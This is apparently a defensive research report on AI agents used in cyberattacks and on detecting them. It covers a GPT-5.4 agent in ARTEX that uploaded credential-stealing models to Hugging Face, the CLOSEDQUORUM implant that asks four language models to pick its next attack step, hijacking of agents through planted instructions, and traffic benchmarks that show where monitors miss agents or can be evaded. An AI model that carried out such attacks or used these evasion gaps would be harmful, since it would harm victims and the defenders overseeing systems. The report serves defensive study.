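On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found an agent publishing fake AI models on Hugging Face. The models stole passwords and keys from anyone who loaded them carelessly. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent ran on GPT-5.4 inside ARTEX, an AI tool for attacking computer systems. Fourteen seconds after uploading the first model, the agent tested it on its own machine. The malware worked and posted the agent's model key, database password and task list to Hugging Face.

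The leaked data also showed that the agent was running a phishing server and a pool of relays that routed traffic through home internet connections. JFrog has high confidence that the malware came from an ARTEX task, but the person directing the agent remains unidentified. The account published a second malicious model five hours after the first, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no stolen data from real victims.

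The malware used the attacker's own Hugging Face repository as a dead drop, so it needed no control server, and a victim's network would have carried only an upload to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not write to it, which requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

This channel is not unique to agents. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) described a malicious software package whose operator was already storing stolen data in Hugging Face datasets. That operator kept the datasets private, while the agent's test exposed its secrets to outsiders.

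### Comparing agents with human operators

In the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when an agent was. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes, or one every 10.5 seconds on average, so it probably worked in rapid bursts with longer pauses in between. The Jerusalem Post mistakenly gives this agent's rate as one command every 1.4 seconds.

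Bursts of commands are easier to see on the compromised machine than on the network. If an agent sends a script containing 30 commands, the machine may log 30 new processes, but the network carries only one request. A human administrator who runs a script produces the same burst. Pace is therefore a better clue when each burst seems to be based on the results of the last, because a prepared script usually can't adapt in this way.

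Agents also finish whole stages of an attack quickly. Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, describes an intrusion in which an agent completed the work after the initial break-in in less than an hour. But one of the campaigns that Faisal describes lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands, about one every two minutes on average. A defender who expects every agent to finish quickly could overlook that campaign.

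**Retries.** One agent tried five ways in a row to gain higher privileges. Another started placing web shells within two minutes of reaching a Windows server, and over the next 26 minutes it put five versions in more than 40 locations. Skilled human intruders also try several methods, but they would seldom leave so many copies. Like the duplicate processes in the Hugging Face attack, the copies give defenders more to find, but they also make an agent harder to remove, since it could keep its access if defenders miss one.

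Agents often label their work openly. In more than half of the campaigns, their scripts contained notes explaining what they were doing and why. The files and repositories in the JFrog case had names containing "evil" and "loot". The agent at the dental clinic instead disguised a scheduled task as a Microsoft OneDrive update, as human malware authors have done for years. Its instructions may explain the difference.

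Tidy headings and long comments are also common in harmless scripts, because administrators and programmers now use the same models. A rule that searched for them would mostly flag model-written code unrelated to any attack. The content of the comments is better evidence, since few maintenance scripts contain comments on how to steal a password.

The agents made errors that a careful human operator would probably avoid. In a campaign against more than 400 targets, an agent accidentally started a file server in its home directory. IT Brew reports that researchers could then read its configuration files and its conversations with the model. Bandcampro's agent used stolen passwords to find a way towards a company's internal network, but the session became so long that the model lost track of its task.

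Some of the exposure comes from the tools rather than the models. An attack agent needs access to its keys while it works, often on the same machine that handles material from its targets. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams showed that a system ARTEX is attacking can run code in the container where the tool keeps its credentials. A target could therefore steal an ARTEX user's keys even if the agent never tested malware on itself.

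## CLOSEDQUORUM: an implant that asks language models what to do

Most of the criminals described so far used agents to help run fairly ordinary attack infrastructure, including control servers. CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows implant that Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reported on 22 September 2026, has no control server of its own. It sends a description of the infected machine to as many as four commercial language models, counts their answers as votes and carries out the winning choice.

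The implant is criminal software doing what its author designed it to do, so it is not a rogue agent in the sense used here. But a rogue agent would produce similar traffic if it copied its loop program and a key to a model service onto somebody else's computer.

### How the implant chooses an action

When the implant starts, it collects the computer's name, Windows version and processor details, and checks whether it has administrator rights. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant*, the implant includes these details in every request, along with a target process that it updates each cycle. A fixed instruction tells the model to act as a malware strategist and make a decision.

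Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists the four options from which the model has to pick one. "Steal" starts three functions that take passwords and other data, "inject" hides malicious code inside another program, and "persist" sets up continued access to the machine. The sample Talos analysed had no code for the fourth option, "move".

The implant contacts DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini one at a time. Markovic (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* that the implant breaks ties in favor of DeepSeek, then Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. If DeepSeek and Gemini returned "steal" while Qwen and Mistral returned "persist", the implant would steal. If one or two services are down, the implant can still use the others' answers. If all four fail, it waits and tries again.

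The models add little here. The implant has only three working actions, so a programmer could replace the vote with a few fixed rules, such as persisting first and then stealing. The implant would then not need to contact a model, which would leave less for a network monitor to find. The models do supply parameters for the chosen action, and they would have more to decide in a version with dozens of options.

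### What "autonomous" covers

Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, calls the design "effort displacement" because the software takes over a whole phase of the attack from the operator and can continue while the operator sleeps. Talos uses "autonomous" to mean that the implant needs no further commands from a person or an attacker's server after deployment. It also has no built-in way for a person to send it commands, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

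The attacker still has to get the implant onto a computer beforehand, write the prompts and the code for each action, and obtain accounts with the model providers. The attacker puts the keys to those accounts into the program when building it.

The attacker also needs somewhere to collect the stolen data. This is presumably a Discord channel, since the program has a setting for a Discord webhook, a web address that accepts automated messages. CLOSEDQUORUM does not need a server to issue orders, but it probably still depends on an outside account that works like a dead drop.

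### No confirmed victims

Nobody has confirmed that CLOSEDQUORUM has been used in an attack. The public sample contains dummy keys and a dummy Discord address, so it could not have used the models or delivered any data. Talos worked out the decision loop by examining the code without running it. Talos learned from development builds how the author inserts the keys, but never observed the whole system working. Traces in the program link the developer to posts, dating back to 2025, on credit-card fraud forums, but Talos has not identified the person.

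This is good evidence that somebody designed such an implant, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave. We don't know how often the four models would have refused, or whether their choices would have been better than random ones.

To Talos's knowledge, CLOSEDQUORUM is the first publicly documented Windows implant to leave tactical C2 decisions to a panel of models. The claim is fairly narrow, because LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team CERT-UA reported in July 2025, already obtained commands from a Qwen model through Hugging Face. TechSpot reports that about a year later Fetterman could identify only about nine named families of AI-enabled malware, some of them research demonstrations. A new search tool has since found about 20 more examples.

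Talos published two related finds in October. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes a control framework with built-in AI that Talos did observe in the wild. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and uses language models to rank its victims' most valuable assets. VOLTA is not evidence that the voting design works, because ranking assets is a different task from choosing an implant's next step.

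### What a defender can still see

Detectors of machine-generated domain names and the DNS information limit would not help, because the implant contacts well-known domains and puts its messages in encrypted web requests. It still leaves several other traces.

| Trace | Where it appears | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar program contacts a model provider | Windows logs that link lookups to programs | A new tool for programmers |
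| One program contacts several providers | The same logs; a proxy log shows only the machine | Software that compares models |
| Requests repeat at intervals | Flow records | A scheduled job that summarises documents |
| A program reads the memory of the Windows login process | Security software on the machine | Antivirus software |

CraftedSignal (2024) offers a rule for the first trace that flags programs in unusual places, such as temporary folders, when they look up a known model provider's domain. It also lists the providers' domains as "indicators of compromise", which is misleading because a lookup of OpenAI's domain usually means only that somebody is running software built on OpenAI's models. The program's location is more informative, but the rule would miss an implant in an ordinary program folder.

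Contact with several providers is more unusual. An employee using chatbots in a browser generally connects to different addresses than a program does, and few programs need DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini in quick succession. Talos's guidance doesn't mention Qwen, but it does mention OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The implant probably reaches Qwen through OpenRouter, so a defender who searched only for Alibaba's addresses could miss those requests. Looking for contact with several providers would not detect LAMEHUG, because it used a single model.

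Timing may help detection if the pause between votes is long enough. If each of four answers takes 1 to 10 seconds, a full vote takes 4 to 40 seconds. With a ten-minute pause between votes, each cycle would last 604 to 640 seconds, which is regular enough for a beacon detector that uses one-minute slots. With a five-second pause, each cycle would last 9 to 45 seconds, and the variation could easily hide the pattern. Encrypted traffic may also carry a fingerprint of the kind of agent that produced it, though an implant that sends the same short question each time is not a typical agent.

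The 3% popularity filter that Daihes and colleagues used would discard Gemini's address at a company with 10,000 devices if 300 of them contacted it. The filter might keep DeepSeek's address if few employees used DeepSeek, so the implant's traffic to the least popular model on its panel could be the easiest to detect.

Talos recommends concentrating on behaviour instead of blocking domains. Decipher quotes its advice to look for programs that contact several of these services and do something suspicious on the machine, such as putting code into a paused program, using Windows' own management system to restart the malware, or reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins.

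Suppose that on a typical day, 60 of a company's 10,000 computers contact at least three model providers, and 30 show an unexplained attempt to read the memory that holds login credentials. If the two were unrelated, both would occur on 60 × 30 / 10,000 = 0.18 computers a day. That is about one false alarm every five or six days, compared with 60 a day from the network evidence alone. The real rate would probably be higher because security testers do both, but most companies could still investigate every case.

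### Why blocking the providers is costly

An attacker's own server usually has no legitimate visitors, so a company loses nothing by blocking it. CLOSEDQUORUM connects to services that thousands of legitimate applications call every day. If a company blocks Gemini, its own software that depends on Gemini stops working too.

If a company approves one of the four providers and blocks the other three, the implant can apparently still act on the approved provider's vote. The company would have inconvenienced its staff and would still have to monitor that provider.

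Akamai, a network and security company, warns that attackers can hide their traffic among the requests people ordinarily send to language models at work. It has found malware that disguises its communication as these requests, so a connection that looks like a prompt and an answer may be malware traffic.

Blocking the model provider is much less disruptive on machines that don't need a language model, such as a payroll database server. On office computers, a company could send all model traffic through a proxy that decrypts it and accepts only requests that use the company's own API keys. The implant's requests would carry the attacker's keys, so the proxy could refuse them without blocking the provider. Decrypting the traffic has its usual drawbacks, and the company would have to keep track of every application allowed to use a model.

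### Refusals, closed accounts and logs

Relying on commercial providers also creates new problems for the attacker. Fetterman lists refusals, rate limits, malformed answers and predictable tie-breaking among the implant's weaknesses.

Occasional refusals would only slow the implant down. Even if each model refused 90% of requests, independently of the others, all four would refuse in only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cycles. The implant would get at least one answer in the other 34%. Over ten cycles, its chance of getting at least one would be 98.5%.

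In practice the refusals would not be independent, because a model that refuses a prompt once is likely to refuse it again. An implant whose prompt openly mentions malware might get four refusals every time. But Gemini refused only some of the dental-clinic criminal's requests, as Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) also notes.

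Closing the accounts would be more effective. Copies of the same build presumably share the same keys, and the operator has no built-in way to send them new ones. If the providers cancelled those keys, every copy would lose access to the models that make its decisions. This would not recover stolen data or remove any persistence from the machine. Defenders would need the cooperation of about four companies, whereas blocking Conficker C's domain names involved 110 top-level domains.

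The attacker could then release a new build with new keys, which are not hard to find. Lenhard describes a market that sells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. Closing an account therefore works better against copies already installed than against the attacker.

Providers can also read the prompts, as Symantec did with its decoy model server. CLOSEDQUORUM's instruction is fixed, so a provider with a copy of the implant could search other customers' requests for the same wording, if it keeps their text. If one API key sent that wording from computers at several unrelated companies, that would be stronger evidence than a match alone.

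There is little public evidence of providers catching implants this way. An earlier backdoor, SesameOp, used OpenAI's API for C2. Microsoft found it on the victim's side while investigating an intrusion in 2025, and OpenAI then disabled the key and account involved. The public accounts of CLOSEDQUORUM come from Talos and the press, and none of the four providers is known to have detected a working copy.

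### Searching files instead of traffic

Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM using CAIRN, a toolkit that searches descriptions of suspicious files without downloading or running them, rather than by monitoring a network. Fetterman (2026) explains in *Introducing CAIRN* that malware with built-in AI tends to contain readable traces such as prompts, providers' addresses and the opening characters of access keys.

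CAIRN has up to 24 filters for finding candidates and sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first shows only that AI-related text is present, and much harmless software contains such text too. The second looks for combinations that suggest the malware uses the AI, and the third matches known families. According to the notes to Beers with Talos' *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, a podcast from the same group, establishing whether any of it works takes considerably more investigation.

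One filter looks for software that runs a model on the infected machine. Such an implant would not have to send prompts over the network, so a file search might find it when a traffic monitor could not. Another filter looks for text meant to make an AI-based scanner classify a file as harmless. Markovic reports that Talos traced one such trick to a security instructor, and that it appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in an attack.

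CAIRN works only on files that somebody has already collected. It suits an implant that criminals distribute in many copies well, but an agent that writes a script for a single job and then deletes it may leave no file to search.

### AI agents in MITRE's catalogues

CraftedSignal files its rule under a technique in MITRE's main catalogue that covers two-way communication through ordinary web services. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks involving AI systems, has a separate C2 technique called "AI Agent".

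That entry covers attackers who take over an agent already present on the victim's system. An attacker might hide instructions in material the agent reads, then use the agent's tools to fetch and run further commands. The attacker can make this control last by changing the agent's configuration or stored context. CLOSEDQUORUM comes with its own program for contacting the models, so the entry fits it only loosely.

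D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links attacks to countermeasures through "artifacts", the files, processes and other things an attack affects. In late August 2026, its *AI Agent* page had a definition of the technique and an invitation for readers to contribute artifacts, but it listed none, so the technique was not linked to any countermeasures.

A hijacked agent would also be harder to notice than CLOSEDQUORUM. The company would have installed the program, which would run from its usual folder and contact its usual provider with the company's own key. Neither CraftedSignal's rule nor a proxy that checks keys would flag it, so a defender would have to detect the hijacking from what the agent did with its tools.

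## The ANT benchmark and what traffic reveals about an agent's task

Useful and harmful coding agents can both send irregular, automated requests to dozens of services, so a monitor can't tell them apart by the timing of requests or the number of destinations. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an agent's task a monitor can infer from encrypted traffic. The ANT (Agent Network Traffic) benchmark is a set of recordings labelled by whether the task was malicious, what kind of work it was and what the agent was doing at each step.

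### Recording agents at work

Li and colleagues ran agents on two Alibaba Cloud servers, gave each task its own isolated network and captured every packet in or out. They recorded 3,114 episodes, each a single attempt at one task, for about $2,200. They used five combinations of software and model: Claude Code with three different models, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Alibaba's Qwen Code with a Qwen model.

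The episodes cover 20 tasks in five scenarios. Four scenarios are ordinary work: programming and data analysis, answering general questions, assessing scientific evidence, and operating applications such as a calendar or an online shop. The three tasks in the fifth scenario, cybersecurity misuse, are to write code for known attack techniques, escape a restricted Python environment, and break into Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice website.

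Li and colleagues split the packet recordings at the start of each step, using times from the agents' logs. A language model then described each step in a few words, such as "SQL injection", and a clustering program merged the 3,295 different descriptions into 47 groups. The researchers checked 2,000 samples and found no substantial errors. The groups are not very stable, though. Groupings from different random starting points had an agreement score of about 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the errors that classifiers make on these groups may come from arbitrary boundaries between them.

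The recordings also show that what a monitor can see depends on where a tool runs. When Claude Code searches the web, the model provider runs the search, so a monitor sees little except traffic to that provider. When Claude Code fetches a page, the monitor sees a name lookup and a download.

### Malicious episodes that resembled ordinary work

The first of ANT's three tests was to decide whether an episode was malicious. Li and colleagues trained 13 existing methods for classifying encrypted traffic, which could use packet sizes, directions and timing but not internet addresses. All 13 were right at least 90% of the time, but a program that called every episode harmless would have scored 90.4%, because 189 of the 209 test episodes were harmless.

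The table gives the results for seven of the methods, converted from percentages into counts.

| Method | Correct, out of 209 | Malicious episodes found, out of 20 | Harmless episodes flagged, out of 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything harmless | 189 | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 189 | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 193 | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC | 194 | 5 | 0 |
| NetMamba | 194 | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion | 195 | 6 | 0 |
| TrafficFormer | 195 | 6 | 0 |
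| Deep Fingerprinting | 204 | 17 | 2 |

Tik-Tok, which uses packet timing, did best, classifying 205 episodes correctly. It made four mistakes, so it must have found at least 16 of the malicious episodes. The other five methods had accuracies between 94.3% and 97.1%. Seven of the 13 methods missed more than half of the malicious episodes.

YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly all of the attacks on the practice website but none of the episodes in the other two misuse tasks. Breaking into a website involves scanning it and sending it many odd requests, which changes the traffic. An agent writing malware exchanges messages with its model just as any other coding agent does, and encryption hides the harmful code.

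Tik-Tok and three other methods did fairly well on all three misuse tasks, so the traffic does contain some sign of misuse. Li and colleagues suggest that the malicious coding episodes differ from normal ones mainly in repeated attempts to get around restrictions, extra calls to the model and changes of strategy. This could explain why the five methods that classify each connection separately and then combine the results found at most six malicious episodes. Each connection may look normal by itself, even when the sequence of the whole episode shows a change of strategy. However, AWF also analyzes whole episodes and did worst of all.

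Twenty malicious episodes are too few for a precise ranking. Deep Fingerprinting found 85% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%.

### Recognising the scenario and the step

In the second test, the methods had to name the scenario. Accuracy ranged from 43.1% to 72.7%, and NetMamba scored highest. Always answering "general questions", the most common scenario in the test, would have scored 34.4%. The methods often confused general questions with scientific evidence, which is understandable because in both scenarios the agent searches, reads and writes an answer.

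Li and colleagues then retrained eight methods on parts of the traffic. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points when they used only the agent's exchanges with its model, and fell by 4.3 points when they used everything except those exchanges. If an intruding agent communicates with its model from somewhere else, the most informative traffic never crosses the victim's network.

The third test was to assign 2,101 short segments to the 47 groups of steps. The eight methods got between 35.5% and 46.2% right, compared with 25% for always answering "search". The ten most common groups contained 72% of the segments but accounted for at least 91% of each method's correct answers.

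The steps a defender most wants to recognise are among the rarest. The groups for trying credentials, obtaining login tokens, probing a sandbox, bypassing a restriction and attempting an exploit had 28 test segments in total. An agent that saves a password for later might produce only one such segment in a long day of programming.

### Identifying an agent or a model

Other researchers have had more success identifying which agent or model produced the traffic. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built AgentPrint to distinguish 50 popular custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. They had an automated browser send each one up to 150 different prompts and recorded the encrypted traffic. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slots and counts the packets and bytes going each way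 in each slot. A neural network then looks for characteristic patterns in these counts. For example, an agent that makes images typically sends some text, pauses and then delivers a large file.

AgentPrint reached an F1 score of 0.866, averaged over the 50 agents. The score was 0.824 with only the traffic between the browser and ChatGPT, excluding other websites the browser contacted during the conversation.

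The choice of agents also made AgentPrint's task easier. Zhang and colleagues left out GPTs that used no special tools and discarded short text-only conversations. Among the remaining agents, AgentPrint tended to misidentify those that mostly wrote plain text. All of the agents ran on OpenAI's servers, so the recordings capture traffic between a person's browser and an agent. They don't include traffic between the agent and outside services, which a company would have to examine if the agent ran on one of its own machines.

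Identifying the model is even easier. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open-weight models. Their classifier named the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is the detection rate averaged over the ten models. Most of the information was in bursts, which are runs of packets going in the same direction.

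The models' servers may have made this easier than it would be elsewhere. One measurement, the size of the smallest burst in a reply, hardly varied within a model and took eight different values across the ten models, so it works almost like a label. This may be because the server attaches some fixed data to its replies. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system, not just the model. They also ran the models on their own hardware, whereas commercial services often bundle and pad their output, which obscures packet sizes.

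### Why purpose is harder to infer than identity

Pouryousef and colleagues also had a classifier guess the type of each prompt, with the model held fixed. One of the six types was adversarial requests, which is about as close as their benchmark comes to judging purpose. Using only the model's replies, the classifier identified the type correctly for 67.4% of prompts. It recognised 71% of adversarial requests but also gave that label to about 7% of the other prompts.

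An agent's identity affects almost everything it sends. The model's speed and the way the server packages text are the same whether the user wants a poem or a computer virus, so every reply gives a classifier more evidence of the agent's identity. The purpose of the task may affect only a few steps, and sometimes only the words in them.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, make a more general argument about behaviour. They describe a running program p by two sets of observations,

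x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)),

where β is its behaviour, such as the commands it starts and the timing of its connections, and ι is its identity, such as the name of the program and of the services it contacts. Suppose an agent and an ordinary script have the same β. A detector f that uses only behaviour must then give both the same answer:

if β(a) = β(b), then f(a) = f(b).

The detector either misses the agent or flags the script. Canale and Soulis call such a pair behavioural twins. Exact twins are presumably uncommon outside a laboratory, and Canale and Soulis accept that a detector with better timing features might separate real agents from real scripts. Their solution is to look at identity as well as behaviour.

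Knowing an agent's identity may not be enough to tell whether it is rogue, either. Two copies of the same coding agent, running on the same model, could upload files of the same size to the same code-hosting site. One file could be a correction the user asked for, and the other a login key that a later agent could use. To tell the uploads apart, a defender needs to know what they contained and what the user had authorised.

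### Adding records from the machine

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program, to find agents that employees use without approval. It checks which program opened each connection and compares the destination with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. If a program is communicating with a model and has also started a command shell, Agent Detector reports a probable agent. It also looks for installed tools, configuration files and traces of recent use.

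Agent Detector was tested on one laptop with 12 simulated agents and nine harmless workloads, and the test was repeated five times. Three of the harmless workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the agents' own scripts but contacted a software registry or an office service instead of a model. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged all three twins. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs.

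This improves on network logs because an analyst gets the names of the program and the user. But the perfect score came partly from fixing the software after seeing the test. An early version flagged a harmless script, and a later one missed all four agents whose model provider used a shared delivery network. Canale and Soulis corrected both faults and acknowledge that those five cases no longer count as independent tests.

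Agent Detector is designed to scan once an hour. When a provider shares its addresses with other websites, the software depends on Windows' record of the name lookup, which lasts one to five minutes. A single scan detected an intermittently active agent in only about a third of cases. If scans were independent, eight in a working day would miss such an agent 4% of the time. A ten-minute job is much easier to miss, because only one in six would coincide with a scan. A known product might leave installation files to find afterwards, but a home-made script often leaves almost nothing.

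Agent Detector also does not test whether an agent is rogue. It marks tools on the company's approved list as approved and never warns an employee who uses only those tools, so an approved agent that opened an unauthorised message store would remain approved. The catalogue lists huggingface.co as a site with many non-AI uses, so a connection to it alone produces at most a low-confidence result. The software could therefore overlook a dead drop there, as a popularity filter could.

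### Reading the tool calls

Tool calls reveal more about an agent's purpose because they contain the commands it gives and the results it receives. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that could read this content with detectors that could not. The main data came from agents working on 80 tasks through the Model Context Protocol, with 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered the requests to a tool, the tool's responses, or both.

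The detector without content used the names of the tools the agent called, the length of each answer and a scrambled number derived from each request. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, was 0.640. Guessing would score 0.5. With the text of the requests and answers, the same type of detector scored 0.917, and a method based on decision trees scored 0.975.

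The detector that scored 0.975 caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of normal ones. On a second collection, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best score was only 0.784.

Reading the content also helped more with some attacks than with others. In one run, a detector that read the content caught 87% of sessions in which the attacker had changed both requests and answers, but only 37% of those in which the attacker had changed requests alone. Swapping one file path for another alters very little text. A rogue agent that saves its notes to the wrong folder might be similarly hard to notice, although Zavrak tested sessions in which an outsider had tampered with the tools, not ones in which an agent had decided to exceed its instructions.

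All of the attacked sessions came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal ones came from eight, so a detector that reads the text could partly be recognising GLM-4-Flash's style. Zavrak acknowledges this but had too few normal sessions from that model to rule it out.

The detector also works only on completed sessions, so it could help an investigation but could not stop an upload. The victim of a break-in usually has no access to these records or to the model provider's logs.

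### From the laboratory to a working network

**Class balance.** Almost one in ten of ANT's test episodes was malicious, and in Zavrak's main data attacks outnumbered normal sessions six to one. On ANT's test, Deep Fingerprinting flagged 19 episodes, of which 17 were malicious. If only one episode in 10,000 were malicious and its error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 106 false alarms for each malicious episode. The methods that raised no false alarms are not necessarily more reliable, because a method that wrongly flags 1.6% of harmless episodes would still flag none of the test's 189 harmless episodes about one time in 20.

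Li and colleagues divided the episodes of each task at random between training and testing, so the classifiers had already seen all three kinds of misuse before testing. They had probably seen many of the exact problems too, because the 3,114 episodes came from only 659 problems. A classifier may therefore score highly by recognising three familiar tasks rather than harm itself.

Zavrak found that a detector without access to content scored 0.898 when training and test sessions shared tasks, but only 0.640 when the test used new tasks. Dividing the sessions at random had let the detector learn which tools each task used. Scores for detectors that read the content fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. ANT has no comparable test with an unseen kind of misuse. None of its 20 tasks involves keeping access after a session ends, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a detector can find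 persistence infrastructure.

ANT's test episodes all came from the same five combinations of software and model as its training episodes, so the benchmark doesn't measure performance on agents outside those five. AgentPrint was tested on unfamiliar agents, and its score fell only slightly, from 0.866 to 0.848. But the test included just 428 recordings from unfamiliar agents, compared with 7,311 from the 50 known ones. Fifty is also a small number next to the more than 750,000 custom GPTs that users had created by October 2024. And AgentPrint only had to recognise that an unfamiliar agent was not one of the 50.

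Changing how the agents worked together had a larger effect. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of ten tasks a team of agents was doing. It was right 83% of the time when the teams were organised as they had been in training. Accuracy fell to 52% when it was trained on teams with a central planner and tested on teams whose members talked directly to one another, or the reverse. The agents on OpenAI's message boards changed how they were organised within days, so a classifier trained on their first arrangement might soon have been out of date.

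*NetAgent* (Fu, Song and Gao, 2026) tested older traffic classifiers on attacks against websites. When they were trained on one collection of traffic and tested on another, the best reached an F1 score of about 0.03. In a separate test, adding ordinary internet traffic to the recordings cut the best methods' scores by about 0.75. The paper's own system, in which language models choose and combine analysis tools, scored 0.90 on the unfamiliar collection and lost only 0.05 with the added traffic. Both collections have been public for years, so the language models' training data may have included information about them. The older classifiers' poor results are still relevant to ANT, because one of those that did badly when conditions changed was TrafficFormer, which ANT also tested.

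The agents in ANT had no instruction to disguise their traffic, and Canale and Soulis say explicitly that Agent Detector is not designed to handle determined evasion. Even changing only the prompts can make a classifier less accurate. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions around their prompts without changing what the prompts asked for, accuracy in identifying the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5%.
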